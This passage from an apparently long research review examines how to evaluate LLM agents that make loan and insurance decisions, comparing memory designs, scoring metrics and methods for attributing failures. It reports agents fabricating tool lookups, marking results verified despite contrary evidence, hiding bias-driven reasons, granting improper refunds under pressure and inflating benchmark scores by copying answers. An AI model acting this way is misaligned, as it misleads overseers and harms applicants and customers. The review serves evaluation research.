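Compliance reconstruction tests only part of the legal standard. The auditor can judge whether a letter is specific, but can't tell from the agent's output alone whether the stated reasons are the real ones. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that the real reasons matter for a law against discrimination because a lender could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a refusal based on race. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, an applicant's religion sometimes changed a model's decision without appearing in its written reasoning, so a letter based on that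 reasoning could pass the audit.

An accurate reason may also not help the applicant much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that when a request fails for several independent reasons, fixing only the one cited in the explanation does not change the decision. If the explanation cites only high debts, an applicant whose credit history is also too short could pay off the debts and be refused again.

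If an application lacks information that the applicant can supply, Regulation B also allows the lender to send a notice that lists what it needs and sets a reasonable deadline, instead of guessing. The agent in run 4, which refused an application with no income document, could have drafted this notice.

The rule is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance on it. The agency's *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two circulars on refusal notices that it withdrew in May 2025, one of them about credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, from the law firm Cooley, describes amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026. None of the three changes it lists concerns refusal notices, but one removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral policy disadvantages a protected group. Srinivasan had cited that liability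 as a reason to later add a fairness score that would compare decisions across many applicants.

The standard for insurance claims comes from state regulation. Under the proposal, a refusal letter passes if it cites the policy provisions that the insurer actually applied.

### A refused claim for a cracked foundation

One of Srinivasan's synthetic cases shows how the scoring works. A homeowner in Chicago files a claim for cracks in the foundation. An engineer's report attributes the cracks to long-term settling, not a sudden event. Exclusion 9 of the policy rules out payment for foundations that settle or crack, so the correct decision is to deny the claim. The file contains about 6,500 tokens in 95 pieces, and the agent's memory can hold about a fifth of it.

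The agent refused the claim and received full marks:

| Score | What the case requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | refuse the claim | 1 |
| Factual precision | policy number, $370,000 dwelling limit, $16,000 repair estimate, $0 payment, Exclusion 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning coherence | the cracks come from long-term settlement; Exclusion 9 rules out the whole loss | 1 |
| Compliance reconstruction | the letter cites Exclusion 9 | 1 |

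Srinivasan counts this as success on all four proposed scores, but the table includes only three of them, along with decision accuracy. A single case can't show whether an agent refers the right cases.

The score for factual precision may also be too high. Its explanation lists only four of the five facts, omitting the dwelling limit. If the agent also left out the limit, the score should have been 4/5. The omission would have done no harm, though, because the most the policy could pay is irrelevant to a claim it excludes.

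Exclusion 9 counts toward three of the scores, so forgetting that one fact would look like three kinds of failure. An agent that forgot it but got everything else right would score 4/5 for facts, 1/2 for reasoning and 0 for compliance.

### Six memory designs

The main experiment used ten synthetic cases, five loans and five insurance claims. Srinivasan first chose the correct decision and reasons for each case, then generated documents that would lead an expert to them, so every case has a known answer and a file containing every fact needed to reach it.

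The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 made all the decisions. Only the memory changed between conditions:

- running summary: the model updates one summary as each new piece of the file arrives, with instructions to preserve facts;
- keyword retrieval: the harness stores the pieces and searches them when the agent has to decide;
- sorted memory: facts go into a searchable store, and reasoning goes into a summary;
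- reversed sorting: facts go into the summary, and reasoning goes into the store;
- fixed form: the model fills in a form with set fields, and rewrites it when it gets too long;
- late summary: the harness keeps a complete log, and the model summarizes it once, when the agent has to decide.

The memory could hold 50%, 20% or 5% of an average case, which was 6,690 tokens long. The tightest budget was therefore about 335 tokens, or roughly a long paragraph. Srinivasan reports these averages:

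| Memory design | Decision accuracy | Factual precision | Reasoning coherence | Compliance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 30 |
| Keyword retrieval | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 30 |
| Sorted memory | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 30 |
| Reversed sorting | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Fixed form | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Late summary | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 25 |

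Each design's 30 runs cover the same ten cases at each of three budgets. None of the six designs referred a case to a person.

Before running the experiment, Srinivasan predicted that summaries would lose more facts than keyword search and score at least 15 points lower on factual precision. Instead, the running summary scored 81 points higher at the loosest budget, 93 points higher at the middle one and 38 points higher at the tightest. The keyword search tended to return passages on the right subject that didn't contain the figures the agent needed. Srinivasan also predicted that sorted memory would lead to the most accurate decisions, but its accuracy was 20 to 70 points below that of the best simple design.

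The first result is large enough to trust despite the small sample, but it compares one simple search with a summarizer instructed to keep facts. Better searches exist, and in the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries lost about a fifth of users' constraints.

Srinivasan argues that accuracy alone would have hidden the failed prediction, and only a score for facts can test a prediction about facts. Anyone choosing by accuracy would still have picked the same design, because the running summary was 70 points more accurate than keyword retrieval at the middle budget.

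The running summary and the late summary differed clearly only at the tightest budget:

| Score | Late summary, tightest budget | Running summary, tightest budget | Late summary, loosest budget | Running summary, loosest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factual precision | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Reasoning coherence | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
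| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

A likely reason is that the running summary can lose a fact at any of dozens of updates, before it is clear which facts the decision will need, while the late summary is written only once. The late summary's advantage depends on the whole file fitting in the model's context window, as a log of 6,690 tokens does but a long mortgage file might not.

With ten cases per budget, the fall in accuracy from 1.00 to 0.50 is a difference of five decisions. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The gaps in factual precision and reasoning coherence are less likely to be due to chance, because each case contributes several facts and steps rather than a single decision. This makes the detailed scores especially useful when there are few cases.

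### Weak points in the test

Srinivasan calls the experiment a pilot and presents the four scores as its contribution, not the ranking of memory designs. The pilot is still needed as evidence that the scores capture what accuracy misses, and several of its features make it hard to use that way.

The cases are short. Srinivasan defines the problem as files too long for a model's context window, but a 6,690-token case would fill about a twentieth of a 128,000-token window. The small memory budgets simulate the loss of information in a long run, but not its other difficulties, such as an agent building on a mistake for hours.

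Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored its own reasoning and compliance. As a check, Srinivasan had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regrade 150 of the runs. The two models' compliance scores correlated at 0.96, but their reasoning scores correlated at only 0.55. In 80% of the matched comparisons between the running summary and keyword retrieval, Sonnet's reasoning scores favored the same method as Haiku's. No human expert graded the notices.

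The harness stored only the first 220 characters of each rationale, about 35 words, so the second judge had little to read. This limit may have affected the original scores too. In a worked loan case, the agent gets 0.5 for reasoning, and Srinivasan explains that the missing step about an employment gap came after the 220th character. But the step that earned credit, about a debt-to-income ratio of 33.4% and a credit score of 779, doesn't appear in the first 220 characters either. The original judge either read more than the first 220 characters or gave credit for a step that wasn't in the text it read.

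In the same case, the agent approved the loan and received a compliance score of 1 because an approval needs no notice. By the proposal's definition, the case shouldn't have had a compliance score. Automatic passes like this one raise the average and make the designs look more alike. If half of a design's cases were approvals, a compliance score of 0.80 would mean that only 60% of its refusals complied. Automatic passes may help explain how keyword retrieval got 0.57 for compliance while stating only 5% of the facts. They could also explain some of the agreement between the two judges.

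The main example of accuracy hiding a difference depends on unmatched samples. Srinivasan compares the fixed form with the running summary, whose accuracies of 0.80 and 0.83 are nearly equal while their factual precision differs by 20 points. But the 0.83 is an average over three budgets, at which the running summary scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.50. The fixed form ran only at the middle budget, on five cases. On those same cases, the paper gives these results:

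| Score | Fixed form | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Factual precision | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Reasoning coherence | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The running summary also has higher accuracy, though by a single case. The detailed scores give the same ranking, but they show a wider gap and where it lies.

Srinivasan's test of abstention couldn't have shown a benefit, because the agent decided all ten test cases correctly without abstaining, so selective accuracy was already 100%. The test, run at the middle budget, added a check to the running summary that referred a case whenever a required fact seemed to be missing. With the check, the agent referred eight cases and decided two, both correctly. At the $200 per referral assumed earlier, the eight unnecessary referrals would have cost $1,600. With three other versions of the check, from strict to permissive, the agent decided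 30%, 60% and 70% of the cases, all correctly.

The tightest budget would have been a better place to test the check, since the running summary got half of its decisions wrong there. Srinivasan goes too far in describing all six designs as failing on abstention. Every complete file supports a definite answer, so a referral is right only when the memory has lost essential information. The late summary never made a wrong decision, so referring cases could not have made it more accurate.

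### Why the scores moved together

The averages in the results table give little evidence that the scores capture separate abilities, because designs that do well on one score tend to do well on the others. Across the six designs, the correlation with decision accuracy is 0.97 for factual precision, 0.98 for reasoning coherence and 0.97 for compliance. Leaving out the two designs with different samples gives 0.98, 0.98 and 0.94. The paper doesn't report these correlations, which are calculated from Srinivasan's published averages.

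Six designs are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, and a true value of about 0.75 would fit the data. Averages also tend to correlate more strongly than individual cases do. The worked loan case, for example, had perfect facts and a correct decision but only half of the required reasoning. Scores that correlate highly can also differ in level. With the late summary, every decision was correct but the reasoning score was only 0.80. The cut rationales may explain this gap, which would otherwise be worth investigating.

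The scores can differ in principle and still move together because the experiment changed only the agent's memory. In run 1 of the loan example, losing the exact income would lower the scores for facts, reasoning and decision accuracy. Overlap between the scores, as with Exclusion 9, strengthens this effect. On a larger scale, general ability similarly makes benchmark scores move together.

LLM judges can add to the correlation between scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined a chatbot benchmark in which judges rate answers on several criteria, and found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. When a model gave all its marks in one response, the marks for different qualities reflected a common impression of the essay, which teachers call a halo effect. Asking for each mark in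 a separate request halved the effect, and the study found no credible evidence that it was stronger in models than in trained human graders. A halo effect could have raised the correlation between reasoning and compliance, which the same model judged, but not the correlation between facts and decisions, since neither score uses a judge.

### When a separate score adds information

Exam designers face the same question when they decide whether to report marks for parts of a test. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, give two conditions. The partial score must be reliable, or people will act on noise, and it must contain information that the rest of the test doesn't. They estimate its value as

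value = 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂

Here *r*₁ is the reliability of the partial score, and *r*₂ is its correlation with the rest of the test, corrected for measurement error. A value above 1 means the partial score predicts a future measurement of the same skill better than the total does. In one medical exam, a partial score with a reliability of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.41 has a value of 1.3, so it is worth reporting. Another partial score, with a reliability of 0.59 and a correlation of 0.82, has a value of 0.9, which is too low to justify reporting it.

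With a correlation of 0.97, even a perfectly reliable score would have a value of only 1.01, and a score with a reliability of 0.9 would fall below 1. At a reliability of 0.8, the correlation would have to be below about 0.83 for the value to exceed 1. Feinberg and Wainer derived the equation for people taking exams, so it gives only a rough idea of how distinct an agent's scores would have to be.

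Larger tests suggest that some separate scores do meet this kind of standard. *InsClaimBench* (2026) gave six models 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, based on real claim materials, and asked whether to pay each one and how much. The models' accuracy on whether to pay ranged from 74.2% to 80.2%, while the share of claims with both the right decision and the right amount ranged from 47.5% to 73.2%. An insurer that compared only the decisions would miss most of the difference between these models.

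Another gap in *InsClaimBench* is less informative because ordinary compounding of errors accounts for it. Models judged up to 95.5% of individual policy rules correctly, but the best one got every rule right in only 36.9% of cases. A case has about 23 rules on average, and 0.955²³ is about 35%.

In the benchmark, models also made correct payments alongside wrong intermediate judgments, for example about what caused a loss. They answered the questions about rules, causes and payments in separate requests, without seeing their earlier answers about the rules. A wrong answer about the cause therefore shows that a model was inconsistent, but not that it based its payment decision on the mistake.

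The reasons for a refusal can differ even when the decisions hardly do. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) showed four small open-weight models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The applicant's finances were identical, but one version placed the home in a neighborhood with a large minority population and the other in a mostly White neighborhood with a similar relative income. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose from nine standard reasons for refusal.

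One model, Mistral-7B, refused the two versions at nearly the same rate. The difference was statistically significant in only 2 of 15 combinations of state and minority group, and was at most about 2 points in those two. Yet when it refused both versions, it gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighborhood version in 12 of the 15. The models are small and answered a single prompt instead of working through a file, so we can't tell from this how common the pattern is among agents. But it shows that checking a model's reasons can reveal differences that an audit of its decisions would almost entirely miss. Checking for rule violations was similarly informative in Cao and colleagues' customer-service tests, where it reversed the ranking of two models.

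To show the same for the four proposed scores, an experiment would have to change more than memory. It could remove the income from one set of files, give a second set to a model that reasons less well, and have the agent use a vague template for its letters in a third set. If the scores are distinct, the first change should lower factual precision the most, the second should lower reasoning coherence but leave the facts intact, and the third should lower only compliance. The test would also need files that no one could decide without more information, and human experts to grade the refusal notices.

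With enough cases, the results on one half could be used to predict the results on the other. A score for facts would be worth reporting if it predicted later errors about facts better than decision accuracy did. The model fees for Srinivasan's main experiment were $11.70, so running a few hundred cases would be affordable, and most of the expense would be the experts' time.

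## How reliably the cause of a failed run can be identified

To build a failure profile, someone has to decide why each run failed. Srinivasan's factual precision metric, for example, doesn't distinguish an income figure the agent lost from one it didn't mention, so an evaluator has to study the run and assign a cause.

Evaluators who label failures after a run need a list of categories, a person or LLM judge to read the run, and a rule for choosing among several errors in the same run. The categories may describe symptoms, such as repeating a step, or causes, such as a false assumption.

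Rules for deciding which step caused a failure vary. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) tells an LLM judge to choose the earliest step that turned valid inputs into a wrong result and, if several candidates remain, to prefer the first one that blocked recovery. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the failure to the step that introduced an error, not to later steps that passed it on or exposed it. In Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, annotators marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. They relied on expert judgment and did not rerun the agents with the correction in place.

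### Three rules applied to one run

Suppose an agent works through the loan file again. At step 6, compaction replaces the exact income with "above the minimum". At step 14, the agent needs the figure, so it reopens the pay statement and finds $142,000. It then divides the monthly debts by this yearly income, gets 4.4%, and approves the loan. At step 21, it writes to the applicant that debts take up 4.4% of income.

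| Rule | Step blamed | What happened there | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest deviation | 6 | the summary dropped the exact income | lost information |
| Step whose correction would have saved the run | 14 | the agent divided monthly debts by yearly income | faulty reasoning |
| Last visible error | 21 | the letter gave the wrong ratio | faulty reasoning |

Keeping the income at step 6 would not have helped, assuming the agent would still have divided by the yearly figure. If 100 runs failed this way, an evaluator who blamed the earliest deviation would report 100 memory failures, while one who asked which correction would have prevented the failure would report 100 reasoning failures. A developer relying on the first report would fix the compaction and still see the same wrong approvals.

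Some runs fail without any step that ruins the task. For example, an agent may give up and hand the customer to a colleague while the correct result is still possible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, searched 596 failed τ-bench runs for a database change that made the correct result impossible. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the step labeled as the cause is by convention the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end of the run.

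Under this convention, a method can easily score well without identifying why a run failed. In the tests, a rule that always selected the last step as the cause matched the label 67–96% of the time, but did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. The share of agents that gave up may be unusually high in these tests, because the agents succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs.

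### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues traced errors to their origins in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. They defined the origin as the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. By this definition, step 6 in the loan run would not count as the origin, because the agent recovered the lost figure.

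A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotated each run by reading the whole trajectory and filling in a form with 38 fields. The team has no figures on how well these records agree with human annotators, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of the 96 records it completed.

In the Who&When runs, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the original errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup the agent never performed, and 11% were observations the agent misread or dropped.

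In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Claude placed the origin of the failure before the step that humans had marked as decisive. It chose the same step in 40 runs and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the plan or a list of facts usually already contained a false assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step the humans marked, so the earlier origins don't mean the human labels were wrong. The 11 later origins are real disagreements. Wang and colleagues checked them by hand and found that most of the human labels marked an error that the agents later repaired.

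The study also shows that it is hard to infer a failure's cause from its symptom. Claude labeled 44 runs "incorrect verification". Sixteen of these began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a garbled handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A developer who knew only that verification had failed could not tell whether the agent should have checked a source, a calculation or the task itself.

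In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had received the evidence but did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of the 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

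The 88% overstates how often agents ignore such evidence in general. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out those where an agent noticed the evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. A reader who knows that a run failed can also spot contradictions more easily.

More than a third of the runs (34) contained a second, independent fault that also led to the failure, so a profile that assigns one cause per failure will overstate how many failures each fix can prevent.

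### Crashes labeled as agents' mistakes

Wang and colleagues also found a cause of failure that labels for agents' mistakes don't cover. Who&When contains 126 runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 by Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator agent directs the others. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%), the model provider's content filter ended the orchestrator's work by rejecting one of its requests. In 25 of those 26 runs, the software around the agents then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

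A simple program searched the text of all 184 runs for the crash, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. The program found no crash in the other 126 runs. Who&When attributes 4 of the 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web.

Those labels may still point to real mistakes, since a team of agents can go wrong long before a crash. But nobody knows whether the agents would have recovered if the software had let them continue. A method that reproduces the labels would not show a developer that many of these runs ended in a crash. A failure profile therefore needs a separate category for failures of the harness or the model provider.

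### Disagreement between readers

Human annotators agree fairly well on which agent caused a failed run, but less well on which step did. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators' first-round labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each looked for the step that was the root cause of failure in 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 went to manual review. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines the views of several annotators and allows a failure to be attributed to more than one step.

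A step that all readers blame may not be the one that caused the failure. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs and recording how often it then succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts before a step and 20% after it, that step lowered its success rate by 40 percentage points.

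Four LLM judges, all from OpenAI, gave 188 answers about these runs. They picked a step as the cause of failure in 162 answers and found no mistake in the other 26. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps (66%). In 43 cases, the judge picked a step that came after the chance of success had already fallen close to zero. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the most damaging step. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps tested.

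These results show that labels are a poor guide to where to intervene, but the blamed steps may still have been wrong. An agent that always divides monthly debts by yearly income will fail as often when restarted before the division as after it, so the restarts would show no drop in success rate at its mistake. Shen and colleagues reduced this problem by using only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, chance would also hide a real drop from 50% to 40% about 35% of the time.

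Many of the failures were also gradual. About two-thirds of the labels (109 of 162) came from runs in which no single drop accounted for half of the total loss. In these runs, no single step can reasonably be called decisive.

### Several corrections for one failure

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses of failed runs by applying the corrections they propose. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and proposed a replacement for one action in each run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. The effect of the correction is the difference between the two success rates. Grok 4.7's corrections had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points.

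In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation for a late delivery. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts, compared with one in five when it repeated its own action. Two other models had it look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none when it repeated its own action. A benchmark that accepts only one step would mark one of these corrections wrong, even though both helped.

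Canale and Soulis also ranked the models by how often each chose the same step as most other models. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on the effect of its corrections. The difference in rank is weak evidence on its own, because no two models differed significantly in how well their corrections worked.

If a failed run succeeds after a correction, that alone is weak evidence that the corrected action caused the failure. In one setting in *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when the researchers resumed them without changing anything. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of the correction with that of the agent's original action.

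Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that something earlier in a run caused an agent to fail needs support from an experiment of this kind. They also want researchers to measure whether the restored state matches the original. Shen and colleagues could exactly reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, so a match can't be assumed.

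### Attribution as a search problem

Judges may miss a cause because they stop reading too soon. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. Human annotators labeled the type of the first consequential error in each run. An LLM judge with tools for searching the record then tried to name that type.

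After its first answer, each judge got three more turns. In one condition, the researchers only asked it to reconsider. In the other, which they call Continual Search, they told it to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. The table shows each judge's F1 score.

| Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
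| GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Claude improved only when it had to look for new evidence, but GPT-5.5 gained just as much from reconsidering. The instruction to search therefore does not always explain the improvement.

On TRAIL, an older benchmark of 148 runs, Continual Search raised Claude's score from 0.482 to 0.543. Voting doesn't help when the judges all overlook the same evidence. A majority vote over four of Claude's answers lowered the score to 0.430, and a panel of four models scored 0.431.

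Continual Search lowered scores on short runs, where the judge had already read nearly everything. On the automatically assembled part of Who&When, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. When there is nothing new to find, further questioning may only lead a judge to change a correct answer.

The method also helped identify failures caused by the benchmark itself, such as a grader that did not match the instructions. Claude flagged only 5% of these at first and 50% after one more turn, without any false alarms. It found no more in two further turns, so half of these failures went undetected. Raj and colleagues also suspect that some of their categories overlap and that some human labels are wrong, which would limit the score of even a perfect judge.

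### A method without step labels

Labeling steps by hand takes a lot of work, so Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, 2026) developed SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without being told which step was wrong. An open-weight model reads each step, and SOAP records the model's internal representation of it, which is a long list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so SOAP learns the common patterns in these numbers and gives a high error score to steps that fit them poorly.

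Later steps often look worse than the original mistake because they build on it. For example, a wrong click may lead to repeated failed attempts to go back. SOAP passes part of a later step's error score back to the earlier steps it depends on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier step.

| Part of Who&When | SOAP | Best competing method |
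|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled teams | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| Hand-crafted system | 34.5% | 21.8% |

These are the shares of runs in which each method identified the labeled step, with all methods using the same 9-billion-parameter model. The test sets held only 63 and 29 runs, so SOAP's lead is about five runs in one and four in the other. Its whole lead on the automatically assembled teams came from passing scores backward, and SOAP's accuracy without this was 39.2%. On the hand-crafted runs, passing scores backward added only about one percentage point.

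SOAP still relies on some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used them on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings. The competing methods kept the settings recommended in their own papers. On the hand-crafted runs, SOAP and its competitors all had to match labels that do not account for the content-filter crashes.

### High scores from clues in the text

Some researchers insert an error into a run so that they know why it failed, but the insertion can leave clues to where the error is. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied Who&When Pro, a larger collection of runs built this way. They trained a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It still found the inserted error in 95–100% of runs from two agent systems. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found it in 58.8% of runs from one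 of those systems.

In that system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Judges trained on these labels scored nearly 100%, but when Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The judges had mainly learned to find where the text ended, so a developer who chose one based on its original score would have been misled.

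Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a similar word-based classifier both scored 50.3% on it. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The inserted and natural failures came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, someone diagnosing real loan decisions would have good reason to prefer GPT-4.1, but couldn't tell that from the overall scores.

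### Benchmark scores that changed after reading the runs

Reading trajectories is more reliable when the question is specific. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined runs by 13 agents on τ-bench's airline tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026). They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, asked LLM judges whether the benchmark had graded the runs correctly, and then checked each task by hand.

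Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected result contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The success rate roughly doubled because excluding 25 of the 50 tasks halved the total but removed almost no passes. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is 10.4 passes, and 40.0% over 25 is 10. Removing 25 valid but very hard tasks would have had the same effect, so the conclusion depends on the manual checks. The later revision of 29 of these 50 tasks in τ³-bench also supports it.

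Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both old models, had about the same pass^5 score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that compared only their scores would have missed this difference.

They also collected cases from other evaluations. In some, agents found the answers to security puzzles in blog posts or copied software fixes from the project's later history, which made their scores too high. A scoring bug in one set of METR's tasks instead lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%.

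One objection is that reading so many runs requires LLM judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one defined behavior is much easier than carrying out the task. Their reply is plausible for checking whether the agent granted a forbidden refund, for example, because a person can compare the judge's answer with the policy, but it is less convincing for finding the origin of a failure, since human readers often disagree about that too.

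### How detailed a failure profile can be

A profile can be less accurate and still be useful when the differences between agents are large. In the earlier insurance example, agent A had 18 memory failures and 2 rule failures, and agent B had the reverse. If a judge labels 80% of each type correctly and swaps the rest, it will report an average of 14.8 memory failures for A and 5.2 for B. The gap shrinks from 16 to 9.6, but a developer would still know which agent needs a better memory. If A truly had 11 memory failures and B had 9, the reported averages would be 10.6 and 9.4, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse.

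A larger sample reduces random error but not consistent bias. For example, a reviewer may repeatedly blame bad reasoning when the agent had lost a figure it needed, because the reviewer can still see that figure in the full trajectory.

Current labels can be used to profile failures by a few broad types, such as lost information, faulty reasoning and broken rules, when the differences are large and the same rule for assigning blame applies to every run. They are too inconsistent to rank dozens of specific causes, because the two models that sorted mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' study often gave the same mistake different specific types. A labeled step is best treated as a place to start looking, and runs with several causes, no clear cause or a crash need separate categories.

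## Designing an evaluation that separates the failure types

To find out why an agent fails, an evaluator has to prepare before the first run. If nobody has listed the facts and rules a decision needs, a reader has to work them out afterwards, already knowing how the run ended. Nobody can tell whether the agent lost a figure or ignored it, or restart the run to test an explanation, unless the harness has saved what the agent saw.

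### What to write down before the run

For each test case, the evaluator lists the facts, inferences and rules that a correct decision needs, and the conditions under which the agent should refer the case to a person. These are some entries for the loan example:

| Kind of requirement | Entry | Check | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | income of $142,000 a year, debt payments of $6,200 a month | a program searches the prompt the agent had when it decided | lost information |
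| Inference | the ratio is 52.4%, above the 43% limit | a program recalculates the ratio from the figures the agent used | faulty reasoning |
| Rule | confirm identity before opening the credit report | a program compares the order of the tool calls | rule violation |
| Referral | ask or refer if the income document is missing | a program looks for a request or a referral | unwarranted guess |

A run can fail several of these checks, so the evaluator should count every failure type that occurs and record the first mistake separately. The test cases must also give each type a chance to occur. Some files should lack a document, some should have a ratio close to the limit, and some should come with an instruction that appears only in a chat message.

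In *Beyond Task Completion: An Assessment Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Systems*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) evaluate agents that manage cloud servers, with separate tests for the model, memory, tools and environment. They specify the expected behavior for each test in advance. They developed the method after existing tests failed to detect that an agent at a partner company had departed from policies and validation steps while completing its tasks.

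Peng and colleagues also recommend fixing the budgets for tokens, tool calls, time and retries in advance. Otherwise a restarted run may do better just because it has more steps left. Shen and colleagues gave ten restarted runs a full budget instead of the remainder of the original one, and in four of them the estimated location of the most damaging step moved by more than three steps.

### What to save during the run

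The harness should save the exact prompt behind each decision, every tool result, and the settings of the model and harness. It should also save a checkpoint before each compaction and before each action that can't be undone, so that an evaluator can restart the run just before the suspected cause of a failure.

A checkpoint can look complete and still not reproduce the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 checkpoints of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so a language model could not cause any differences between runs. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored run differed from the original for 9 of the 24 checkpoints. When they failed 20% of the time, it differed for 20 of them. The checkpoints had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers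 saved that position too, all 24 restored runs matched the originals.

Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so only a comparison with the original run exposed the fault. The success rate did not reveal it because the final result was the same every time.

Exact replay may be impossible when another company hosts the model. In a small check by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of four repeated requests to a hosted model reproduced the original output. In that case, evaluators have to compare success rates over many reruns instead of comparing individual runs.

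### Programs first, judges for the rest

Programs can check most of the table above with little compute and give the same answer every time, but those answers can still be wrong. Peng and colleagues cite an audit of graded software tasks in which an LLM judge disagreed with handwritten checks in 1.4% of cases and with tests inherited from the original projects in 32.4%.

Questions such as whether a refusal letter gives a specific reason require an LLM judge. Kirgis and colleagues advise refining the judge's criteria on one set of runs, then comparing its labels with human labels on a second set that has similar numbers of runs from each class. The comparison shows how often the judge misses a failure and how often it raises a false alarm.

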